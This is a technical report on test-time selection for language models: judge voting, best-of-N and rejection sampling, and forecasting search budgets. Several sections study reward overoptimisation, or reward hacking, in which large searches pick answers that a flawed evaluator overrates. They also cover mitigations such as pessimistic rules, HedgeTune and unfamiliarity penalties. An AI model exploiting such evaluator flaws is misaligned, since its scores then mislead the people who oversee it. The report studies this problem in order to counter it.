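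Taking a majority vote over more judge calls amplifies the verdict that most calls already give. An answer that three quarters of calls accept will almost always pass a large vote, and one that a twentieth accept will almost never pass. This helps when an answer that most calls accept is right and does harm when it is wrong.

Iyengar gives the exact condition for when the harm is greater. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true and false acceptance rates of one call, and Tₖ and Fₖ those of a majority vote over k calls, with k odd. On a given task, voting lowers precision exactly when

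Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁.

Voting must increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones, because precision depends only on F/T once the generator's accuracy is fixed.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers are right. Of the 600 wrong ones, 360 are plausible, and each call has a 75% chance of accepting any one of them. For the other 240, the chance is 5%. The table, adapted from Iyengar's examples, shows two ways the judges might treat the right answers.

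| How judges treat right answers | Calls per answer | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept 360, never accept 40 | One | 360 | 282 | 56% |
| | Very many | 360 | 360 | 50% |
| Accept each one 60% of the time | One | 240 | 282 | 46% |
| | Very many | 400 | 360 | 53% |

Voting accepts 78 more wrong answers in both cases. Precision falls in the first case because voting accepts no additional right answers, but rises in the second because it accepts 160 more. A higher false acceptance rate therefore does not by itself show that voting does harm.

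With all MATH-500 problems pooled, going from one call to nine multiplied the acceptance of wrong answers by 1.052 and of right answers by 1.026, which meets the condition. Precision fell on 61% of individual problems, but the average precision per problem barely changed, and the share of problems solved changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, nine calls multiplied the acceptance of wrong answers by 0.75 and of right answers by 1.07. Precision rose on 86% of questions, and the gain in questions solved grew from 1.2 points with four candidates to 4.8 with 64.

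Those gains don't account for the extra calls. When Iyengar counted each call against the budget the same as a new candidate, always using nine calls scored 1.7 points lower than the best split of the budget on MATH-500 and 3.8 points lower on GPQA.

Combining repeated verdicts from one model can also raise or lower accuracy. On Zhao and colleagues' benchmark of hard cases, taking the majority of five verdicts raised o1-Preview's accuracy at picking the right solution of a pair from 84.5% to 92%. It lowered GPT-4o's from 43% to 35%, because GPT-4o already tended to favour the wrong solution.

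### What users receive

The third argument is that people who use a coding agent care whether its patch works, and a test of the whole system measures that directly. Such a test can also reveal differences that a test of the evaluator misses, as it did for the two critics from Wang and colleagues that had the same AUC.

AI companies have often published results for whole systems. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* gave two sets of scores on SWE-bench Verified. For the "high compute" scores, Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke the visible regression tests, and used "an internal scoring model" to choose among the rest. This raised Claude Opus 4's score from 72.5% to 79.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%. Anthropic described the procedure in the same words for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score rose from 77.2% to 82.0%. Neither announcement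 includes the number of attempts, how the scoring model was trained or its error rates.

These figures show that the selection procedure was useful. Choosing at random among the attempts would give about the single-attempt score, so selection added roughly five to seven and a half points. But there is no way to tell how much of the gain came from the regression tests and how much from the scorer, or how many correct patches the scorer failed to select.

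OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* similarly reports that o1 averaged 74% on AIME 2024 with one sample, 83% with the consensus of 64, and 93% when "a learned scoring function" ranked 1,000 samples. The different sample counts behind the last two figures make the scorer's contribution harder to judge. More samples might not have helped the consensus much, though. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, Zhao and colleagues found that majority voting on AIME did no better with 10,000 samples than with 50.

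*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI system that placed in the 49th percentile at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The system wrote many programs for each problem and used hand-crafted strategies to choose 50 to submit, based on the public tests, further tests that the model wrote, and a learned scorer. It scored 213 points. Submitting programs at random would have scored 156, so the selection procedure as a whole added 57 points.

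Academic groups tend to describe their selectors more fully. CodeMonkeys, a software repair system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, produces ten candidate edits for each issue, each with its own test. It shortlists the three edits that pass the most of these tests, and a separate model-driven procedure, which can write and run new tests, picks the winner. Another team can rebuild each stage and find which one caused a failure.

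The appeal to users also holds only if they get the system that earned the score. A customer who runs Claude Opus 4 once per issue is using the system that scored 72.5%, and the 79.4% figure applies only to someone who also has the internal scorer.

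## The view that harder search exposes the faults and the selection rule should change

A developer can make a system worse by giving it more compute, even when users get exactly the system that earned the score. Extra draws don't lower precision in rejection sampling, but in best-of-N a new candidate replaces the current winner if it scores higher. If the evaluator badly overrates a few rare answers, a large enough pool will contain one, and the system will submit it. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. Those who see it as the main danger worry more about faults that search exploits than about faults that a good score hides, and they want to change the rule that picks the winner.

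A variation on the running example shows how small the fault can be. The generator is right 30% of the time. As before, 3% of its output consists of careful, correct answers that score above the ordinary ones, and the evaluator's scores don't separate the other correct answers from wrong ones. Now suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong but scores above everything else.

| Candidates | Pool contains an overrated answer | Best-of-N accuracy |
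|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 10 | 1% | 46% |
| 100 | 10% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |
| 10,000 | almost always | about 0% |

Removing the fault would raise the evaluator's AUC by less than 0.001, so a test on randomly chosen answers would probably miss it. But large searches depend on the very top of the ranking, which corresponds to the part of the ROC curve near its origin.

### Measuring the rise and fall

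Cobbe and colleagues saw this pattern with their verifiers in 2021. Accuracy improved as they sampled more solutions per problem, up to a few hundred, and then began to fall.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect more systematically. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers. They then used the proxies to select among a generator's answers and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

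The researchers plotted the gold score against how far selection had moved the system away from the generator's usual output. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-N it depends only on N:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N, using natural logarithms.

With d = √KL, the gold reward followed the curve

R = d(α − βd).

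Here α sets how fast the reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further selection lowers it. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the reward is α²/(4β). Both constants vary with the proxy. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.25 for illustration and measures reward in standard deviations above the generator's average answer.

| Candidates | KL | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
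| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The decline is slow because KL grows only with the logarithm of N. Going from 147 candidates to 1,000 reduces the gain by 5%, and the gain would not disappear until about 24 million candidates. Gao and colleagues chose the shape of the curve using data up to 1,000 candidates, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the curve predicted the results well.

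Ordinary noise does not explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores two points above average then has an expected true reward one point above average. The winning score overstates the answer's quality, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so more search does not hurt. For the true reward to fall, the errors must be worse among the highest-scoring answers. Gao and colleagues suggest how this could happen. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to favour length, and selection may then favour answers that are too long.

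Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and more training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Generator size made surprisingly little difference. Generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL.

The smooth curve is an average over many questions. One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, the proxy chose "A sponge". With 100, it chose an answer about a tornado, which had a much lower gold score. With 30,000, it chose an answer about a pothole, and the gold model scored this above the sponge. So the gold model also has faults, and the experiment measures how far the proxies depart from the gold model rather than from human judgement.

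### How much search the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve changes with the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Suppose true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, an evaluator learns from M comparisons, and a share p of all possible answers is relevant to any given prompt. If K is the KL divergence that selection is allowed to reach, then

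gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. In this model the evaluator has no information about any other answers, so selection can't do better on average than picking the best of those 2pM. Searching beyond that point doesn't help, and may do harm if the evaluator is flawed.

In the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters chose among up to 8,192 answers. The best gold reward each proxy achieved grew roughly as √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two. Returns diminish quickly under either curve. Increasing M 500-fold raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

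This gives developers a reason to search less when they have little preference data. But p is an abstraction that nobody can calculate from a dataset, and Aouad and colleagues found each proxy's best N by checking the gold scores.

### Limiting how much a high score can count

Developers who train a model against a learned reward face the same problem. Liu and colleagues describe the usual precaution of subtracting a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' training runs, this penalty did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. Best-of-N has no separate penalty, so N alone controls both how many good answers the system finds and how far it exploits the evaluator's errors.

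In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse this conflict. They assume that the evaluator's score is close to the true reward on the generator's typical answers, with mean squared error ε². They compare the system with a better model that it is meant to match. How hard it is to match that model depends on a coefficient C, which is the better model's probability of giving an answer divided by the generator's, averaged over the better model's answers. They call C coverage, but it is different from the pass@N used elsewhere in this report. If the generator is right 30% of the time, and the better model gives only right answers, in the same proportions as the generator gives them, C is 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

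For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, the expected shortfall of best-of-N is at most

C × log(1/ε)/N + √(N × ε²).

The first term shrinks as the pool becomes more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because best-of-N can make a rare answer up to N times as likely to be submitted as it is to appear in a single draw. In the example, overrated answers are 0.1% of draws but 10% of submissions when there are 100 candidates.

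Huang and colleagues also prove that no selection rule can guarantee a shortfall much below ε√C, and that best-of-N can have a shortfall of order ε^(2/3) even with the best choice of N. With ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and C, the best-of-N shortfall is about 4.6%, compared with 1% for the lower bound.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, makes an answer's chance of winning rise in proportion to its score above a cutoff. It works as follows:

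1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) is exactly 1. The developer chooses β, which controls how cautious the rule is.
3. Draw new answers one at a time, and accept each with a probability proportional to max(0, (score − λ)/β).
4. Submit the first accepted answer, or one last draw if N attempts produce none.

Suppose four equally common answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With β = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.5, and the rule submits the highest-scoring answer 75% of the time and the second-highest 25%. With β = 0.4, the cutoff is 0.1, and the rule submits the top answer only 44% of the time. Best-of-N with a large pool would almost always submit the top answer.

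For a fixed β, the guarantee holds however large N becomes. The best β is about ε/√C, and a developer usually knows neither quantity.

Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic rule on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems from Cobbe and colleagues, with a reward model called OASST. As N grew, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell, while the pessimistic rule's accuracy held up. It is less clear whether the rule improves on best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Huang and colleagues report several cases where their rule reached a higher peak. But Block, one of Huang's coauthors, also co-wrote *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), which reports that well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better in practice, either in quality or in the number of samples it needed.

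### Counting wins instead of rewards

Sriraman and Block argue that the earlier analysis is too pessimistic about best-of-N because it measures performance by expected reward. Many reward models learn only from comparisons, so the size of a reward may mean little. They instead use the win rate, or how often the submitted answer is better than a fresh answer from the generator, with ties counting half. They also define the evaluator's error through comparisons, assuming that it puts two random answers from the generator in the wrong order with only a small probability ε.

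Judged by win rate, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any rule can be, up to a logarithmic factor. The worst cases for expected reward involve a few rare answers with very large rewards, but in a win rate, an answer ten times better than its rival still counts as only one win.

The win rate counts every loss equally, so it is a poor measure when some mistakes are much worse than others. A patch that opens a security hole counts as one loss, the same as a patch that is slightly clumsy.

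On tasks where every answer is either right or wrong, the two measures agree. If the system is right with probability q and the generator with probability p, the win rate is ½ + (q − p)/2. Huang and colleagues had already shown that well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal for such tasks, so the new result matters mostly for open-ended tasks such as dialogue.

Too large an N still does harm under either measure. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a simple variant: draw N candidates, keep the top N/M by score (rounded up), and submit one of these at random. No answer can then become more than about M times as likely as in a single draw. The shortfall in win rate is at most of order

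M × ε + 1/N + (the part of the better model's output that this limit puts out of reach).

This bound does not grow with N, and in that sense the method "provably eliminates reward-hacking". The paper is purely theoretical, but the running example gives an idea of what the rule can do with a very large pool.

| M | Share of candidates kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 49% |
| 32 | 3.1% | 96% |
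| 100 | 1% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0% |

With M = 32 or 100, the rule beats best-of-N's peak of 87%. With M = 1,000, it keeps only the overrated answers, and every submission is wrong. The developer no longer has to limit N, but still has to avoid setting M too high.

### Finding the point where search starts to hurt

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) try to find the best setting directly. They assume only that the developer can get true rewards for a sample of answers, for example from a stronger but more expensive judge. The evaluator's error doesn't have to be small.

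Their method, HedgeTune, replaces each score with its percentile u, between 0 and 1, and uses the sample to estimate the true reward r(u) at each percentile. In best-of-N, the winner's percentile has density N × u^(N−1), so the expected true reward is the integral of r(u) × N × u^(N−1). HedgeTune looks for the N at which this stops rising, by solving

∫₀¹ r(u)(1 + N ln u) u^(N−1) du = 0.

In the running example, r(u) is 0.28 for the bottom 96.9% of scores, 1 for the next 3%, and 0 for the top 0.1%. The solution is N ≈ 102.

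HedgeTune can also tune two other rules. Soft best-of-N picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score), so all candidates are equally likely when λ is zero, and the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N as λ grows. Best-of-Poisson runs best-of-N with a random number of candidates, one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. For a given average score, its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible. It has only one setting to tune, but it can still overoptimise if that setting is too high.

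Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that would make it easy to search for a setting. They claim that as N grows, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has a single peak or trough. They state this for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the right answers are those between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the evaluator's scores and those above the 99.9th. Best-of-N is then right 73% of the time with 25 candidates, 30% with 250 and 99% with 5,000. The theorem holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. Otherwise the equation can have several solutions, and a developer who stops at the first may miss a better one.

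In a synthetic test, the researchers generated 60,000 answers to one summarisation prompt and made the proxy score equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where the two moved in opposite directions. When this affected the top 5%, soft best-of-N with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N, from about 50 candidates onward. The researchers also trained small proxies on a gold model's preferences, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where true reward declined, tuning λ prevented it. Where a proxy's scores were consistently at odds with the gold model's, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

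### Penalising unfamiliar answers

The remedies described so far treat answers with the same score alike. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of answers that differ from the generator's usual output. They assume the reward model is accurate on typical answers and unreliable on unusual ones.

To measure how unusual an answer is, they take the reward model's internal representation of it at a chosen layer. They train a second, smaller network to predict this representation, using the generator's own answers to training questions. The network should predict poorly on answers unlike those it trained on, so its squared error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The system then picks the candidate with the highest value of

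score − λ × prediction error.

Training the predictor requires no labeled answers, and using it to score a candidate adds only about as much compute as running the reward model. The table gives accuracy with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and OASST as the reward model. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K, while BIG-Bench Hard contains varied reasoning tasks, many of them not mathematical.

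| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, best N | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Reward model, 512 candidates | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty, 512 | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone, 512 | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty added almost ten points at 512 candidates and beat the best result the reward model achieved without it at any N. On BIG-Bench Hard, best-of-N nearly collapsed, falling much more steeply than Gao and colleagues' curve would suggest. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best there.

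The reward model's representations seem essential. When Yu and colleagues used a randomly initialised network as the target instead, GSM8K accuracy at 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9%.

One example from Yu and colleagues suggests that some of the gain comes from penalizing answers in the wrong format. The reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. They think the solution looked unfamiliar because it ignored the required answer format. A short program could also catch such answers, so it would be useful to know how much of the improvement remains after a format check.

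### What a safer rule leaves unknown

These methods can limit the damage from an evaluator's errors without identifying the errors. In the running example, keeping the top 3.1% reduces overrated answers to about 3% of submissions, but the developer still doesn't know which answers they are or what they have in common. The unfamiliarity penalty does mark individual answers as unusual, but an unusual answer isn't necessarily wrong.

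Most of the methods also have a setting that is hard to choose without true labels, and rarer errors take more labels to find. If one answer in 1,000 is overrated, a random sample of 300 labeled answers has a 74% chance of containing none. HedgeTune would then find no peak and recommend the largest N available. A developer would need about 3,000 labeled answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one overrated answer. Labeling the highest-scoring answers first would find such errors sooner, but this is a way of testing the evaluator, and changing the selection rule was supposed to reduce the need for such testing.

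A setting may not carry over to new tasks either. Yu and colleagues got their best results on GSM8K by combining the reward model with a strong penalty, but on BIG-Bench Hard that combination did worse than dropping the reward model.

A cautious selection rule also does worse when the best answer is rare. On the AIME problem where only one of Zhao and colleagues' 200 solutions was right, best-of-N would have submitted it. Sriraman and Block's rule with M = 25 would have kept eight solutions and chosen among them at random, with a one-in-eight chance of being right.

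## Can results at a small search budget show what happens at a large one?

A developer could choose a search budget cheaply by trying a few small ones and extending the trend. Iyengar's formula for verified success shows why this can go badly wrong. It also holds for a system that draws N answers and submits a random one of those the evaluator accepts. If a is again the chance that a draw is both right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all, then

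verified success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

When N is small enough that the evaluator will probably accept nothing, the second factor is close to N × s, so s cancels and the success rate is about N × a. Wrong answers that the evaluator accepts add to s but not to a, so they barely affect the success rate at small budgets. At large budgets, the second factor is close to 1 and the success rate approaches a/s, the precision ceiling.

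### Two evaluators that start out alike

The evaluator in the running example accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Suppose a stricter evaluator also accepts 90% of right answers but only 2% of wrong ones. With a generator that is right 30% of the time, a is 0.27 for both, while s is 0.34 for the original evaluator and 0.284 for the stricter one.

| Draws | Accepts 10% of wrong answers | Accepts 2% of wrong answers |
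|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 45% | 46% |
| 4 | 64% | 70% |
| 8 | 77% | 89% |
| 16 | 79% | 95% |

The evaluators tie exactly at one draw and are 1.5 points apart at two. Accepting a wrong answer lowers the score only if the system would otherwise have submitted a right one. With one or two draws, the alternative is usually a blank, and most benchmarks give zero for either a blank or a wrong answer.

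A difference of 1.5 points is hard to detect. A developer who tested each evaluator on a separate set of questions, all of this difficulty, would need about 17,000 questions per evaluator to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at two draws. At 16 draws, the developer would need about 70 per evaluator.

Counting wrong answers separately from blanks would reveal the fault at a much smaller search budget. At two draws, the system submits a wrong answer 11.6% of the time with the original evaluator and 2.4% of the time with the stricter one, even though the success rates are almost equal.

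Iyengar also proves that a search of N draws loses at most N times the chance that a single draw is both wrong and accepted, compared with the same search using an evaluator that accepts the same right answers and no wrong ones. If an evaluator accepts one in 1,000 wrong answers, a ten-draw search loses less than one percentage point, so its score gives almost no information about the fault.

The two evaluators also differ less on common summary measures than in their ceilings. The AUC is 0.90 for the original and 0.94 for the stricter one. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* relates the shortfall to Youden's index, the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate, which is 0.80 and 0.88 respectively. The ceiling, however, depends on the ratio of the two rates, which is 9 for the original and 45 for the stricter one.

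### Two ends of the ROC curve

An evaluator's ROC curve has the true acceptance rate τ on the vertical axis and the false acceptance rate f on the horizontal axis. A threshold that accepts everything corresponds to the point at the top right corner, where both rates are 1. As the threshold rises, the point moves down and left along the curve towards the origin, where the evaluator accepts nothing.

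Dorner and colleagues analyse rejection sampling without a cap on the number of draws. A stricter threshold takes more draws on average, so a small search budget corresponds to the top right of the evaluator's ROC curve and a large one to the part near the origin. Accuracy on a question is C × p × τ, where C is the average number of draws, p is the generator's accuracy and τ is the evaluator's true positive rate at the chosen threshold.

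Early gains come from discarding the answers with the lowest scores. If those are all wrong, the curve is flat at the top right, and accuracy rises at first by p for each extra draw on average. If they are right as often as other answers, the slope there is 1 and accuracy doesn't rise. Later gains depend on separating right from wrong among the answers with the highest scores. If the curve leaves the origin with slope m, accuracy approaches

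mp / (mp + 1 − p).

An evaluator can be good at rejecting obvious nonsense and poor at judging polished answers, so neither slope determines the other.

The two evaluators above only accept or reject, but a developer can get intermediate levels of strictness by using a biased coin to choose between two rules. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that this gives the points on the straight line between the rules. Here, the developer would accept some of the rejected answers at random. Accuracy then rises from 30% by 25.5 points per extra draw with the original evaluator and by 25.8 with the stricter one. At an average of 2.9 draws, both systems are right about 80% of the time. Accuracy with the original evaluator stops rising there, while accuracy with the stricter one continues to rise, reaching 95% at 3.5 draws.

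Best-of-N uses the whole curve. Let ψ(f) be the share of all answers that score below the threshold with false acceptance rate f. A wrong answer wins only if the other N − 1 candidates all score lower, so

accuracy = 1 − N(1 − p) ∫₀¹ ψ(f)^(N−1) df.

With two candidates, this reduces to p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUC. Any two evaluators with the same AUC therefore perform equally well at N = 2, even if their ROC curves have different shapes. As N grows, the part of the curve near the origin dominates the integral, and best-of-N approaches the same limit as rejection sampling.

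### What early results leave open

Dorner and colleagues prove that an evaluator's best-of-N accuracy at small budgets doesn't determine the limit it approaches as the budget grows. For any evaluator whose accuracy levels off below 100%, any budget n and any margin of error, there are two other evaluators that match its accuracy within that margin up to n candidates. As the search grows further, the accuracy of one falls to zero, while the other eventually reaches 100%.

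A tiny share of overrated answers is enough to cause this. If one answer in 10,000 is wrong but scores above all the others, these answers change results by at most one percentage point up to N = 100, but a large enough search almost always selects one. If the top-scoring answers are right instead, a large enough search almost always selects a right answer.

Iyengar's formula for top-score selection makes the same dependence explicit. It divides the scores into bands, multiplies the chance that the winner comes from each band by the share of answers in that band that are right, and adds up the results. In the earlier example with rare overrated answers, the winner among 100 candidates is an ordinary answer 4% of the time, a careful one 86% and an overrated one 10%. These winners are right 28%, 100% and 0% of the time, respectively, which gives the 87% accuracy reported earlier. As N grows,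 the winner becomes more likely to come from the highest band, and accuracy approaches the share of answers in that band that are right.

If a higher score always means better odds that an answer is right, the ROC curve is concave and more search never lowers accuracy on a right-or-wrong task. Medlock and Oppenheim (2020), in *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests*, prove that a threshold on the score is the best possible test if and only if the curve is concave. Even with a concave curve, rejection sampling that is still improving at the largest budget tried could gain nothing more or eventually reach perfect accuracy.

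Dorner and colleagues tested their formulas with Qwen3 and Llama models as generators and evaluators. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of a few GSM8K questions and had evaluators score them from 0 to 10. On one question, best-of-N accuracy was almost the same for different evaluators up to three candidates and then diverged. The formulas closely matched the simulated searches, but they used the same 1,000 answers to estimate the ROC curves and to simulate the searches. The match is therefore better evidence that the mathematics is correct than that the results could have been forecast.

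They also ran the full GSM8K and MATH-500 test sets with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator. On GSM8K, evaluators based on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B performed the same at low compute, and a gap appeared as the search grew. On both sets, rejection sampling did better than best-of-N at the same average number of draws, but the difference disappeared at larger budgets. Comparing selection procedures at a small budget can therefore also be misleading.

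*Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) reports 185 curves from existing sets of scored answers that the researchers had held back from tuning. The median curve came within about three points of its best accuracy by ten candidates. Across a larger group of 217 curves, none had fallen more than about three points below its earlier best by 64 candidates. These results make the theorem look less alarming for modest searches. But the sets behind the 185 curves held only 100 answers per question, so larger searches mostly redrew the same answers, and many rare faults could not have appeared.

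Accuracy can fall with larger pools. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, stored 512 answers to each of 1,319 GSM8K questions from three generators. With the reward model OASST, the average score of the selected answers kept rising with N while accuracy peaked and then fell, so a developer who watched only the scores would have missed the decline.

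### Labelling single answers

Dorner and colleagues' theorem applies to a developer who knows only how accurate the system is at small budgets. A labelled pilot also records whether each answer was right and the evaluator's decision about it, so the developer can estimate a and s directly. Telling the 10% evaluator from the 2% one with the reliability used above takes about 190 labelled answers per evaluator, compared with the 17,000 questions needed at two draws.

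For an evaluator with a fixed threshold, a and s determine success on a question at every N. A pilot can therefore predict the results of a large search where extending a curve fails. Although the pilot uses only single draws, we can use them to measure the error that will limit the large search.

Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, extends this to a whole set of tasks. It works as follows:

1. Draw typically 8 to 64 answers to each of a sample of tasks, and record the correct labels and the evaluator's verdicts or scores.
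2. Estimate how difficulty varies between tasks, how often the evaluator errs, and how far different generators fail on the same tasks.
3. Calculate the expected success of every available combination of generators, sample counts, and evaluator calls or thresholds that fits the budget.
4. Choose the combination with the highest predicted success.

Iyengar calibrated the planner on half the tasks in a dataset and tested its choices on the rest. In each setting, a version of the planner came within about 0.02 to 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. Always using the strongest model fell about 12 points short on MATH, partly because a single answer from that model exceeded the smallest budgets, so the rule submitted nothing at those budgets. On competitive programming with real public tests, the planner's 0.3-point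 advantage over always using the strongest model was not statistically significant.

The planner can choose well even when its forecasts are poor. Suppose it predicts success rates of 50% and 46% for two options whose true rates are 40% and 36%. Both forecasts are ten points too high, but it still picks the better option. On MATH, with a simulated evaluator, the largest forecast error averaged 11.1 points, while the planner's choices were only 0.54 points below the best. Much of the error arose because the two halves of the task set differed in difficulty, and this difference affected all the options.

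The table compares its forecasts with those of a power law fitted to the pilot's success curve. It gives the average error in percentage points for budgets larger than the pilot's.

| Task and selection method | Largest N | Iyengar's formula | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH and CodeContests, simulated evaluator | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| CodeContests, public tests | 8,192 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, score threshold | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
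| SWE-bench Verified, highest score | 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

The power law predicted better than Iyengar's formula in the last row, so extending a curve can work over a short range. The formula did poorly there because top-score selection depends on the few highest-scoring answers, and a small pilot gives little information about them. Replacing the measured tail of the score distribution with a bell curve changed a five-point overestimate into a seven-point underestimate.

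The planner also assumes that draws are independent for a given task and that the pilot resembles later use. In a test of coverage forecasts on 175 software agents, every method greatly underestimated success when given small pilots made up of the oldest systems, because later systems were much stronger.

*Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics* (2026) takes another approach, forecasting the gain from best-of-N from statistics of a model's sampled answers before a reward model has scored any of them. These statistics would be identical for the two evaluators in the example, so they alone could not be used to tell the evaluators apart.

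### Measuring the whole curve

A developer can instead run the larger searches and measure accuracy at every budget of interest, but the budget with the highest measured accuracy may rank first only by chance. Sarkar and Baichoo therefore construct a band around the curve of measured accuracy against budget that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true accuracy at every budget simultaneously. The band still applies no matter how the developer then chooses a budget.

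The paper's main study used 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and search budgets from 1 to 64. A conventional design with a fixed sample size would need 192,000 generated answers to estimate every point to within 1/32, or about three percentage points. The paper's method needed 79,133, which reduced the cost from $4.61 to $1.91.

The new method is more efficient because it asks the same questions repeatedly. A design that picks questions from a fixed benchmark at random has to average out differences in difficulty between questions, which accounted for about three quarters of the variance at 64 candidates in the existing datasets. The new method instead visits every question in each round and compares pairs of rounds. It estimates the noise that remains within questions from cases where two searches on the same question differ in whether the winner is right. It stops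 extending searches to the largest budgets once it has measured the results there precisely enough.

Best-of-N doesn't require a label for every answer. Its winner changes only when a new answer scores higher than all the earlier ones, so only those answers need checking. The study used 6,160 labels, but many answers were repeats, so it needed only 256 distinct calls to the grader.

The resulting curves separate the generator's ability from the evaluator's. Coverage rose from 73.6% with one answer to 96.0% with 64. Best-of-N, which scored each answer by the model's average log-probability for its words, reached only 76.7%, and majority voting reached 78.7%. A shortage of right answers therefore doesn't explain the small gain from best-of-N.

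Such a band gives no information about budgets beyond the largest one measured. Sarkar and Baichoo prove that this limitation is unavoidable. To certify budgets up to K within a margin ε, any valid method must generate on the order of K/ε answers, even if correctness involves no other noise. Otherwise it can't rule out a rare answer that would beat all the others and change the result at K. With a margin of 1/32, K/ε is 2,048 for K = 64 and 320,000 for K = 10,000.

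The main guarantee also assumes independent answers and applies only to the listed questions. Extending it to new questions brings back the variation between questions and widens the band. On the 185 existing datasets, the method typically needed 26% fewer answers than the most efficient competing method at 64 candidates. But with an allowed margin of 1/16 instead of 1/32, it needed more answers than its competitors on every dataset.

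### Choosing N from logged answers

Some developers already have user feedback on a model's answers, but only for the one answer each user saw. Schweisthal and colleagues use such data to estimate how best-of-N would have performed. For each logged prompt, their method requires one answer with its true reward and a pool of new, unlabeled answers. HedgeTune, the earlier method for tuning N, requires a true reward for every answer it samples.

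The estimator simulates best-of-N on each pool and uses a model to predict the winners' rewards, which it averages. It then corrects this average using the logged answers, whose true rewards are known. If a logged answer scores higher than a fraction u of the generator's answers, best-of-N is about N × u^(N−1) times as likely to submit it as a single draw is. The estimator multiplies the prediction error on each logged answer by this weight, then adds the average of the weighted errors to the original average.

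Statisticians call this type of estimator doubly robust. The correction removes bias on average even if the reward predictor is poor, and a good predictor makes the estimate more precise. On GSM8K, estimates that used only predicted rewards, without the correction, remained biased even when the reward model ranked answers accurately.

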